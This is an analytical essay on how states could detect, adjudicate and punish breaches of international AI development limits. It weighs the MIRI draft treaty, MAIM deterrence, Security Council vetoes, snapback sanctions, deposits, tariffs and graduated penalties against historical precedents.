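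Without inspectors, a state would have to judge its rival's progress by spying. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two ways to get this wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or it might miss a better algorithm that needed few chips. DeepSeek surprised officials in Washington in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less than its American rivals. If each side fears that the other will attack on such evidence, both have a reason to attack first.

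Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs to see the forbidden activity before it can credibly threaten to punish it. An agreement that allowed inspections from the start would avoid the problem for large data centres, but not for research in an ordinary office.

### Hidden and hardened projects

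Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets for now. A frontier data centre contains billions of dollars of hardware and gives off so much heat that its owners could not easily put it underground. Most AI companies also have weak security.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect security to improve, perhaps with the help of AI that finds and fixes weaknesses. Cyberattacks and covert sabotage might then fail, leaving missiles as the only threat. That would be much more dangerous, since a state could no longer start with a milder measure. They add that even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have done severe damage.

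Supporters of MAIM therefore want states to leave their own projects exposed, by building data centres far from cities and not fortifying them. Delaney mentions that states might even forgo the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could see what they were doing. Weaker security would also make it easier for criminals and other governments to steal the models.

The MIRI draft would make such threats somewhat more credible by putting all large clusters of chips in monitored facilities. The inspectors' list of sites would also show an attacker where to strike, which is one reason a government might refuse to provide it. A shared off-switch would stop the chips with far less risk of war than an attack, but governments do not have one yet.

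Targets may also become smaller. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a training run that now needs 20,000 chips would need about 740 of the same chips. A ban on research into better algorithms might slow this trend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that sabotage could hold back AI for a while but not permanently.

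### Do both sides see the same danger?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that MAIM works only if the governments involved already believe in it. A government that doesn't think its rivals are frightened enough to attack may ignore their warnings and then mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war.

Delaney estimates how likely this shared understanding is in a case where the United States leads and China makes the threats:

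- There is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
- If so, there is about a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage.
- If it did, there is about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these three probabilities gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgements, and they are not really independent, because China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to fight back. An agreement on AI limits might raise all three, since both governments would have publicly acknowledged the danger. If each rose to 80%, the product would be 51%.

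Delaney also thinks the United States would be more willing to back down if China restrained its own AI development. A punisher that kept to the limits itself would meet this condition. But a state that secretly broke the limits was probably not very convinced of the danger, and it might see the punisher's attack as ordinary aggression.

### What Article XII allows

The MIRI draft would write a similar threat into a treaty. Article XII allows "Protective Actions", including cyber operations and military strikes on AI hardware, against anyone who is developing, or about to develop, superintelligence in breach of the limits. The attacker needs credible evidence, and the action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, members must first try the draft's economic and diplomatic measures.

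As soon as security permits, the attacker must publish the purpose of the action, its targets and the conditions for ending it. The attack must stop when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, when the target state has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. The attacker may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government.

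Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave such threats unstated. They spell theirs out because they think clear consequences deter better and written conditions may prevent abuse.

The rule that economic measures come first may matter less than it appears to, because sanctions are so slow compared with breakout times that a government could call almost any serious breach an emergency. The breach in the made-up case, however, would probably not justify force without separate evidence that the major power was working towards superintelligence.

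The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers a response to an armed attack. Many international lawyers deny that this right permits force against a danger that is still developing.

### Would a nuclear power accept an attack?

Members would also promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. A nuclear power that had just lost a data centre to foreign missiles would have strong reasons to break this promise. Its citizens would demand a response, and its other enemies would be watching for weakness. In May 2025, India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, answered each other's strikes with conventional weapons for four days before they agreed to a ceasefire.

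Patell and Guest study a related promise, an American commitment not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states. A public promise of this kind is credible only if the government would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. The target of a Protective Action would already be accused of breaking the treaty, so it would have little reputation left to protect by honouring another part of it. Patell and Guest also warn that a country's intentions can change with its leaders, and the government under attack might not be the one that signed the treaty.

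The target might not even have to admit to breaking its promise, because the promise covers only measured actions that meet the requirements of Article XII. The target could say that the action against it was disproportionate or rested on false evidence.

The public statement could make restraint even harder. If nobody claims responsibility for a data-centre fire, the owner's government can call it an accident and avoid a confrontation. Once a rival announces that it caused the fire and why, failing to respond looks like giving in. The statement may reassure the target that the attack has limited aims, but it removes the main advantage of covert sabotage.

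The promise would probably be more useful for restraining the other members. If they kept it, the attacker would face the target's anger but not sanctions from them too. With fewer consequences for the attacker, the threat would be more believable.

### The strikes on Iran

In June 2025, Israel launched airstrikes on many of Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States joined nine days later, partly to disable the Fordow enrichment plant. Scher and colleagues cite the strikes as a precedent for Article XII, along with Stuxnet and the UN sanctions on Iran. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

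The Iranian case is good evidence that governments will sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology, even without Security Council approval. It is weaker evidence that the threat of force deters, because Iran kept enriching uranium through years of sanctions and sabotage, and it built Fordow inside a mountain, presumably in case of attack.

Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so its attackers could expect to survive whatever it did in return. The United States has never bombed the nuclear sites of North Korea, which does have them. A threat to strike a secret data centre in a small country without nuclear weapons would be fairly believable, especially if the United States and China both supported it. The strikes on Iran offer much less guidance on whether the United States or China would attack the other.

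The attacks came about fifteen years after Stuxnet, so the attackers had a long time to study their targets and try other measures. A state responding to a breach of AI limits might have only months.

Force can also make later verification harder. Scher and colleagues' other precedent is Operation Desert Fox, the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors. The inspectors left shortly before the bombing began and could not return until late 2002. If a defector responded to a strike by expelling inspectors, the other states might destroy one data centre but lose the ability to inspect the rest.

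## Who would declare a breach, and could the accused block it?

Before governments can impose an embargo together, they have to agree that a breach has happened. Inspectors can only report what they find, as they did with the model in the made-up case. Some body with authority still has to rule that the major power broke the agreement. If the major power has a vote on that ruling, the eleven punishers may never get as far as weighing the cost of a response.

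### How the MIRI draft handles an accusation

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, any member can raise a concern about another. The accused must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and they think even five may be too long. The training run in the made-up case takes a week on 20,000 chips, so it could be mostly finished before the explanation is due.

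The accused could also use the five days to prepare a cover story. Under Article IV, a government that discovers a forbidden training run on its territory must report it and stop it. A government caught conducting one could say that a company had disobeyed it and that it had just shut the project down. It would then appear to have done what the agreement requires.

An accuser that isn't satisfied with the explanation can go to the Executive Council, which governs the agreement. The Council can demand more monitoring, require the accused to surrender hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. It can also order a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The accused then has 24 hours to open the site, and officials from other members may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime.

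The Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either could block a finding against itself. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions, and no article makes an accused member abstain. The draft doesn't define "proactive", so a lawyer could argue that a ruling on a violation is reactive and doesn't need consensus. Even then, a majority on a two-member Council would require both votes.

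It could also make the evidence harder to collect, since a challenge inspection needs the same consensus. Even changing these rules later would require both countries' consent.

A defector other than these two would have no vote, but either of them could use its veto to protect the defector, perhaps as an ally or to get something from the other in return. The remaining members have no vote either, although the Council may invite some of them to its discussions. Adding members to the Council would make it more representative, but each new member would also have a veto.

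Under the draft, an ordinary training run that needs approval can start only after American and Chinese inspectors have both approved it in writing. The run therefore can't go ahead if the inspectors disagree, whereas in a dispute over a breach, disagreement between the two countries prevents punishment.

Scher and colleagues say they gave the two countries this power because it reflects geopolitical reality, and that powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their security. This is a reasonable defence. Neither government would be likely to sign a treaty that let others convict it, and either might well ignore a conviction. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council insisted on their veto in 1945 for much the same reason.

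### Acting without a finding

A veto would not fully protect the defector, because its rival could act alone. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the agreement's technical staff would have to share everything they learned with both. Article XII lets a single member act on "credible evidence", even by force, and the draft does not bar a member from imposing sanctions by itself.

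General treaty law also lets a party respond alone in some cases. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if a serious breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend its own compliance. A breach of AI limits would arguably qualify. If so, China could resume development in response to an American breach without needing an American vote.

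The veto does prevent a common ruling that other governments can follow. Suppose the United States announces that China has trained a forbidden model, China denies it, and Washington asks Germany and Brazil to join an embargo. If the Council had confirmed the breach, German and Brazilian leaders could tell angry exporters that the agreement called for sanctions. Without that finding, they would have to take Washington's word over that of a major customer to join.

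The draft also gives less clear protection to a state that imposes sanctions than to one that attacks. The promise not to retaliate covers only Protective Actions, and trade restrictions are among the steps that should come before them. China could therefore answer German sanctions with its own without breaking that promise.

A government that is mistaken or lying can also use the right to act alone. The Council must review each Protective Action afterwards, but the United States and China could each block an unfavourable conclusion about their own actions.

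Governments faced this problem after a chemical attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites a week later, before inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had reached the town. The OPCW did not formally blame the Syrian air force until January 2023. Until then, the three governments had to defend the strikes with their own assessments, while Russia claimed that the attack had been staged.

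### Leaving before a ruling

A member that expected to lose a dispute might try to leave. Article XV would require it to decide that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, wording that also appears in older arms treaties. During the 12 months' notice, it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond the precedents they could readily find.

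This would require the United States to give up most of its roughly 11 million H100-equivalents to leave an agreement that restricted their use. It is hard to imagine any American government doing so. Finke argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, and suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, which is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements in one earlier survey. A member could then leave in time to respond if an outsider rapidly built a large data centre. But a member that wanted to break out of the limits could withdraw on the same notice, and it would keep its chips unless the agreement required their removal.

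North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was much less orderly than the process Article XV provides for. The NPT requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors asked to visit two suspected nuclear waste sites, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, it announced that it needed to give only one more day's notice, and left.

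Scher and colleagues treat North Korea's announced exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a withdrawal, but Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check compliance with the NPT, referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council took no action, partly because China objected, and imposed its first sanctions only after North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006. By then, North Korea had had more than three and a half years to work on its weapons while governments disagreed about the country's legal status.

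### Can a majority overrule the accused?

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on binding sanctions or force, so a permanent member accused of a breach could veto those. The day after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it vetoed a resolution against the invasion, though 11 members voted in favour.

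The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the accused much less power. Any member can request a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused votes. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on this convention but replaced its voting rule with consensus. In the convention's first 25 years no member requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because finding nothing would have embarrassed the accuser.

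Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under pressure after a sarin attack near Damascus. Investigators from the United Nations and the convention's organisation later blamed Syrian forces for several chemical attacks, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The convention's members bypassed the veto in June 2018 by voting to have the organisation's staff identify the attackers. In April 2020, the organisation's new team reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons three times in March 2017.

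The executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons. Syria did not comply, and on 21 April 2021 the organisation's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office. The suspension needed only two thirds of the votes cast, so Syria and its allies could not block it.

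This took four years from the attacks, far longer than any of Gan's breakout times, and the punishment was mild. The members could only recommend harsher measures, such as sanctions. Only the Security Council could have made sanctions binding, and Russia and China had already vetoed them there in February 2017. For most governments, the majority vote did settle whether Syria had broken the rules, which would help a country trying to assemble a coalition.

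### Turning the veto round

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal wanted a punishment that Russia and China could not veto. Under the deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. The deal included a snapback, a rule under which the sanctions return automatically unless the Council decides to keep them suspended. It works in three steps:

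1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council that it believes Iran has seriously failed to meet its commitments. It does not need anyone else's agreement.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that continues the sanctions relief.
3. If it does not adopt one, the old sanctions return.

A permanent member can bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution in the second step, which would keep them lifted, but it cannot use its veto to protect Iran from them.

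France, Germany and Britain started the process in August 2025. The resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief failed on 19 September with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It fell five votes short, so no veto was needed. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned at the end of the month.

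| Procedure | What it takes to act against the accused | Can the accused block it? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft's Executive Council | Agreement between the United States and China | Yes, if it is one of them |
| UN Security Council | Nine votes and no veto | Yes, if it is a permanent member |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, suspension of rights | Two thirds of the votes cast | No |
| Iran snapback | One participant's complaint, unless the Council votes to continue relief | No |

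Countries can still dispute who may start a snapback. In 2020, the United States tried to start one, two years after it had left the Iran nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members said that it no longer had the right, and nearly every government ignored its announcement that the sanctions were back. In 2025, Russia again denied that the process was valid, this time arguing that the three European countries that started it had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. Britain replied that the rules required only a notification from a participant.

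### Did states apply the restored sanctions?

The European Union and Britain reimposed their own measures within days. Russia and China said that the UN sanctions had ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when the Council's resolution endorsing the deal was due to expire. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," the Russian representative said, as quoted in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

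Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they could obstruct the committee that was supposed to oversee them. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) describes a draft account of the committee's first nine months, during which it held no meetings. The committee received 13 requests for exemptions from asset freezes, so at least some governments seem to have considered the freezes binding. Russia and China answered each request by repeating that they did not recognise the committee. They also opposed updating the sanctions list and appointing eight experts to monitor compliance, and then objected to the draft account itself.

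The dispute also disrupted the Council's unrelated work. By August 2026, the Council had not agreed on who would lead any of its committees that year, the longest such delay in its history (The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock*, 2026). In September, Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the expert panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it (Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*).

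The United States then proposed a monitoring panel outside the Security Council. It also accused Russia of sending Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). VOA also reports an American claim that Russia supplied attack helicopters in January. If these claims are true, Russia, a permanent member of the Council, was openly breaking the restored arms embargo, and no UN panel existed to investigate.

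It is hard to tell how much the restored sanctions hurt Iran, because the United States and Israel began a new bombing campaign in February 2026 and American forces later blockaded Iranian ports, which probably mattered much more. Iran had announced that it would suspend its latest inspection agreement after the sanctions returned, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Inspectors had already lost most of their access after the strikes of June 2025, and the sanctions did not restore it.

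The legal dispute may have given Iran less reason to leave the NPT. An analyst quoted in The National's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran* (2025) suggested it might have this effect if Iran and its partners refused to recognise the sanctions. Iran was still a member a year later.

### How much proof is enough?

Iran's enrichment was well documented when the snapback began, but an AI breach might be much less certain. The MIRI draft gives little guidance on how certain the Council must be, and Article XI sets no standard of proof. A challenge inspection requires "credible information" and an attack requires "credible evidence". This wording seems to require little more proof for bombing a data centre than for inspecting one.

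Article II requires members to assume that AI development which breaks the training limits without authorisation is aimed at superintelligence. Nobody would therefore have to prove what the major power in the hypothetical case intended, though an attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate.

Proving that the training run took place could be harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors check the register, partly by repeating some of the work on computers that both sides trust, and then assess whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden run.

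Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 99% of the chips' time over a year. The missing 1% is 365,000 chip-days, and the run in the made-up case needs only 145,000. The missing time could include two such runs, or it could all be repairs and idle machines. A defector could also spread a run over several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible with enough political will, but they expect many of the methods to be hard to protect against a determined government.

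Doubt of this kind has a different effect on each punisher. Suppose punishing a guilty state is worth 10 to a government before costs, and punishing an innocent one does 8 of damage. The government will join an embargo if

10 × chance of guilt > cost of the embargo + 8 × chance of innocence

| Cost of the embargo to the government | Chance of guilt it needs before joining |
|---|---|
| 4 | 67% |
| 8 | 89% |
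| 12 | It will never join |

If the evidence suggests an 80% chance of guilt, the first government joins the sanctions and the second asks for more proof. The third would refuse even if the accused confessed, but it can also ask for more proof, and outsiders can't easily tell the two apart. The defector therefore only needs to maintain enough doubt to give reluctant governments an excuse, even if it convinces no one that it is innocent.

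### What would a false accusation cost?

A lower standard of proof would take away that excuse, but more innocent states would suffer. Suppose one member in 20 is cheating, and inspectors flag 90% of the cheats and 5% of the innocent members. Slightly more than half of the flagged members would be innocent. A further inspection could clear most of them, but under the MIRI draft the United States or China could block that inspection.

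Mistaken punishment also weakens deterrence, because a government compares what would happen to it if it cheated with what would happen if it complied. It will comply if

(chance of punishment after a breach − chance of punishment without one) × cost of punishment > gain from the breach

In the example from the first section, an 80% chance of losing 20 from a chip cut-off was enough to deter a breach worth 10. That threat would no longer be enough if innocent members had more than a 30% chance of suffering the same cut-off.

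In-kind retaliation makes a mistaken finding of a breach especially dangerous. If the United States wrongly concluded that China had cheated, and resumed its own AI development in response, China would see a real American breach and could respond in the same way. The two would then be racing even though neither had set out to break the limits.

A false accusation can also protect a later offender. In early 2003, the United States and Britain told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. UN inspectors had found no stockpiles and wanted more time, but the two countries invaded in March. Their own searches afterwards found no stockpiles either. After the sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the British government asked Parliament to support military action in principle. Many members brought up Iraq in the debate, and Parliament refused by 285 votes to 272. Less than three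 weeks later, UN inspectors confirmed that someone had used sarin.

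## Which treaty terms would make punishers willing to punish?

Even with clear proof and a ruling that the major power could not block, the eleven punishers might prefer a deal to an embargo. Negotiators can write into the treaty who must punish, what the punishment is and who pays for it, though they can't change how much their countries trade with each other. Economists have worked out several such terms in theory, and governments have tried some of them in other fields.

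### Letting only some members punish

Barrett's punishers hurt each other because they all punish at once, so later economists proposed agreements in which fewer members punish. *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) compares one global treaty with two regional agreements, in which only members from the defector's own region punish it. In 2008, Froyn and Hovi proposed a single agreement that assigns a set number of members to punish each breach while the others keep complying. Fujita and Takashima give the conditions under which each plan works.

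Suppose there are five states with the payoffs of Barrett's first example. If *z* states cooperate, a state that defects gets 3*z* and a state that cooperates gets −4 + 3*z*. With these payoffs, Froyn and Hovi's plan requires exactly one punisher.

| What happens in the round | Defector | Named punisher | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone complies | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| One state cheats | 12 | 8 | 8 |
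| Penance, with all four others punishing | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Penance, with only the named state punishing | 8 | 12 | 8 |

The defector gains 1 by cheating and then loses 3 during its penance, so cheating leaves it worse off. If it refuses the penance, it gets 9 instead of 8 in that round but still has the penance ahead of it. The named punisher gains 4 by not complying and loses 3 because it no longer contributes. It therefore gets 12 while it punishes, compared with 11 if everyone forgave, so it refuses to renegotiate. With two punishers, each would gain 4 and lose 6, so both would rather forgive.

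The same rule works for larger groups. Among twelve states with these payoffs, the named punisher gets 33 instead of 32, and the defector's payoff falls to 29. With the payoffs in Barrett's third example, 200 states could sustain full cooperation if 149 of them punished.

Barrett's claim that no plan could do better than his depends on requiring that none of the other states want a pardon. The three bystanders would want one, because they get 8 during the penance and would get 11 after a pardon. But under Farrell and Maskin's definition, a pardon needs every party's consent, so the named punisher can block it alone.

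Barrett's stricter requirement makes more sense if states can pay each other. In the five-state case, the defector and each bystander would gain 3 from a pardon, or 12 in total, while the punisher would lose only 1. The others could offer the punisher 2 to grant the pardon, and everyone would be better off. The plan therefore needs a punisher that the others cannot easily buy off, which is hard to ensure when the defector is a major power.

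Regional agreements achieve less. With the same payoffs, each region can sustain two members, so four of the five states cooperate instead of two. The fifth state stays outside and does better than any of the four members.

Asheim and Holtsmark's later paper, *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009), lets states choose any level of effort and shows that a fully efficient agreement is still possible if they care enough about the future. Slow detection has the same effect as impatience, because it delays punishment. Fujita and Takashima point out that under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, nobody could confirm a violation until two or three years after a five-year commitment period ended. Punishment that came this late would be useless against a breach of AI limits that could succeed within months.

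In these models, punishers are rewarded with permission to stop complying, which a government that fears advanced AI may not want. A plan that Heitzig and colleagues published in 2011 may suit AI better. It shifts obligations from states that have complied to states that have not, without changing the total.

An AI agreement could reward punishers by giving them part of the defector's computing allowance. Suppose each of the twelve states may use 100 units of monitored compute a year for approved training. After a breach, the defector's allowance falls by 55 for a year and each of the other eleven gets 5 more. The total would remain 1,200, and the cap on any single training run would still apply. The others would need a further threat in case the defector refused to accept the smaller allowance.

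Negotiators could also apply the idea to ordinary trade by naming a punisher that would profit from the penalty. For example, a country with a struggling car industry might be happy to put a tariff on the defector's cars. But one country's tariff would hardly hurt a major power, which could direct all its threats at the punisher.

### Trade restrictions that cost members little

The Montreal Protocol on ozone is the best-known treaty with a penalty that was in the interest of the countries imposing it. From 1990, members banned imports of the damaging chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later restricted products that contained them, such as refrigerators. The bans cost them little because members were giving up the chemicals anyway and their own manufacturers had substitutes to sell. The bans also stopped production from moving to non-members, so members had a reason to enforce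 them even if no outsider joined the treaty.

Barrett credits the threat of trade restrictions with deterring countries from staying out of the Montreal Protocol, and notes that the Kyoto Protocol had no such threat. The restrictions were probably not the only reason countries joined. In 1990, members also agreed to create a fund to help poorer countries with their costs, and China and India joined only afterwards.

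The number of members matters too. Trade sanctions hurt the target most when many countries impose them on a few, but three countries that stop trading with everyone else mostly hurt themselves. Fujita and Takashima describe a 1997 model by Barrett in which trade sanctions can sustain full cooperation if the treaty sets a minimum number of participants. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least eleven countries, with two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controls, had ratified it.

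The equivalent for AI would be a ban on trade in AI chips and AI services with a defector. Members' own AI companies would probably welcome a ban on a competitor's models, though their customers might not. But the United States, the largest producer of ozone-depleting chemicals, supported the Montreal Protocol from the start. If the United States or China broke AI limits, the other members would be trying to shut out one of their main suppliers.

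A broader penalty is a tariff on everything a country exports. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed that a group of countries set a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, says members who failed to meet their obligations would also face penalties.

Nordhaus calls a tariff of this kind an external penalty, because it comes from a trading relationship that has nothing to do with the climate. Retaliation in kind is an internal penalty, because states can only choose among the payoffs in the original problem. In a simple version of his model without external penalties, stable groups have only two or three members. He cites Barrett's later review of treaties, which found that few had made countries do much more for a global public good than they would have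 alone. The few that did included external penalties.

Nordhaus finds that a relatively low tariff brings most countries into a climate club as long as the carbon price is no higher than $50 a ton. At $25 a ton, a 3% tariff gives outsiders a strong incentive to join, according to the Niskanen Center.

A low tariff can benefit the country that imposes it. Suppose a large country puts a 3% tariff on a product that costs 100 abroad, and foreign sellers cut their price to 99 to keep their customers. Buyers now pay about 102, or 2 more than before, but their government collects about 3, so the country gains about 1 on each item it still imports. It loses a little on the items that buyers give up, and this loss grows quickly as the tariff rises. A small tariff is therefore easier to threaten credibly than an embargo, unless the target retaliates.

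Tarr (2026), in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, would allow a surcharge of up to 10%, with exemptions for products that help reduce emissions. The game-theory study *Rethinking climate agreements* (2024) finds that an efficient combination of tariffs and in-kind retaliation could lead to better agreements. All these results come from models, and no group of countries has yet tried a club like the one Nordhaus proposed.

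A low tariff would put much less pressure on a state that broke AI limits. China's exports are worth about a fifth of its GDP. If every country put a 3% tariff on them and Chinese companies absorbed the whole cost, China would lose about 0.6% of GDP a year. A loss that size might persuade a country with no frontier AI industry to accept inspections, but it would hardly deter a government that expected superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance. Nordhaus's result has the same limitation, since it holds only while members only have to adopt a moderate carbon price.

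### Deposits that a defector forfeits

Each member could instead put money into a common fund when it joined and lose the money if it broke the treaty. The other members would still need a ruling that it had done so, but they would not have to stop trading with it.

A forfeited deposit also gives punishers less reason to pardon the defector than an embargo does. An embargo hurts both sides, so both can gain by ending it. The deposit goes to the punishers and is worth about as much to them as to the defector, so they have no reason to return it unless they get something better in exchange.

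If a breach is worth 10 to a government and it expects an 80% chance of losing its deposit, the deposit must be more than 12.5 to deter the breach. The eleven punishers would then share more than 12.5, or about 1.1 each. This makes them willing to punish, but it also gives them a reason to convict an innocent member. Giving the money to a neutral cause, such as safety research, would remove that reason, but the punishers would then gain nothing by punishing.

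Iran accepted an arrangement of this kind in 1981, as part of the settlement that freed American hostages in Tehran. It put $1 billion into an account in the Netherlands, from which a tribunal could pay Americans who won claims against Iran. Iran did not have to approve each payment. It also promised to refill the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million, but it stopped doing so in the early 1990s. The deposit worked well while the money was there, but Iran's promise to add more was as hard to enforce as any other promise.

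Under European Union rules from 1997, a euro country had to lodge a deposit only after it had persistently run too large a budget deficit, and the deposit would become a fine if the country did not correct the deficit within two years. Germany and France broke the limit, but in November 2003 EU finance ministers put the procedure against them on hold. No country has ever lodged such a deposit. The ministers faced the usual temptation to forgive, which they could have avoided only by collecting the money beforehand.

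Under a treaty limiting AI, a deposit of 1% of GDP would be almost $200 billion for China and around $300 billion for the United States. China could draw on its foreign reserves, but the US Congress seems very unlikely to approve such a deposit. Even these amounts might not deter a government determined to build superintelligence.

Each government would also have to trust whoever held its money. China watched the United States and its allies freeze Russia's reserves in 2022 and could reasonably fear losing its deposit in a crisis over Taiwan unrelated to AI. Members might prefer to keep some of their AI chips on each other's territory, since a defector would then lose computing power as well as money. They could also fear losing the chips in an unrelated crisis, but governments that host each other's chips could at least deter each other from seizing them.

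### Compensating the punishers that lose most

An embargo can be worthwhile for a group but not for every member. Suppose each of eleven punishers values an embargo at 2. The embargo costs the three that trade most with the defector 4 each, and it costs the other eight 1 each. The total benefit of 22 exceeds the total cost of 20, but the three would each lose 2, so they would refuse to join. If each of the other eight paid 0.8 into a fund for the three, the fund would hold 6.4, slightly more than their combined loss of 6, and all eleven could gain.

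The eight contributors would keep only 0.2 each, so a small error in estimating the costs could make the bargain fail. If the embargo cost each of the three 5 instead of 4, the total cost would exceed the total benefit, and no payments among the punishers could make it worthwhile for all of them. A forfeited deposit could cover the shortfall because the money would come from the defector.

The UN Charter offers very little help to countries that suffer losses from enforcing sanctions. Article 50 gives a country with special economic problems from enforcing Security Council measures only a right to consult the Council about them. Twenty-one countries invoked it in 1990 and 1991 over the embargo on Iraq. The United States and other donors raised more than $10 billion, mainly for Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, whose cooperation they needed against Iraq. Other countries with heavy losses got much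 less. A government considering an embargo on a state that broke AI limits would probably not expect much help unless the treaty already provided for it.

Governments that impose sanctions also have to deal with the industries that lose sales. When the United States restricted grain exports to the Soviet Union in January 1980, it took over some exporters' contracts and supported grain prices. Farmers still objected, and President Ronald Reagan ended the embargo in April 1981, although Soviet troops remained in Afghanistan. Compensation may delay pressure to lift sanctions, but the industries that receive it still have reasons to want their customers back.

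Compensation suits a chip cut-off much better than a general embargo, because the losses would be smaller. If an embargo on China cut German GDP by 5% in the first year, Germany alone would lose more than $200 billion, and no fund would cover such losses for a whole coalition. Members could more easily compensate Malaysia for idle data centres, or a chip company for lost sales.

### Starting with small penalties

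A penalty proportional to the breach would cost the punishing states less than a full embargo, so the threat to impose it would be easier to believe. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the rules for most world trade, limits retaliation in this way.

A country that loses a WTO case first gets time to comply, often around a year. If it doesn't, the winner may raise tariffs on the loser's goods, but only enough to match the trade that the winner is losing, as determined by arbitrators. Retaliation goes ahead unless every member, including the winner, agrees to stop it, a rule that resembles the Iran snapback. In a 1999 dispute over European rules on banana imports, the United States requested $520 million a year in retaliation, and the arbitrators allowed $191.4 million.

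A country that wins a WTO dispute chooses which goods to target, so it can pick ones that its own consumers can buy elsewhere and that matter to politicians in the other country. In 2003, the EU prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods after WTO judges ruled against American steel tariffs. President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs in December, before the EU imposed its own. Small countries have less success. In 2007, arbitrators let Antigua and Barbuda retaliate by up to $21 million a year for American restrictions on online gambling, but it never did, and the restrictions remained.

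The WTO's cap on retaliation would be much too weak for AI limits. It covers only continuing losses, so a country that breaks the rules for three years and then complies faces no penalty for those years. Under the same cap, a defector could finish a banned training run, stop, and keep the model without penalty. A penalty that only matches the harm may also be too small to deter a defector that hopes to escape detection.

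Those are problems with the WTO's rules rather than with graduated penalties in general. Members of an AI agreement might answer a late report with extra inspections, an unreported run of 10^23 operations with a smaller computing allowance, and a run above the cap with a chip cut-off. They would add tariffs if the breach continued. Such a scale would give officials options between an embargo and nothing. But it would have to let them skip steps, because a few extra inspections would not deter a government planning one decisive breach.

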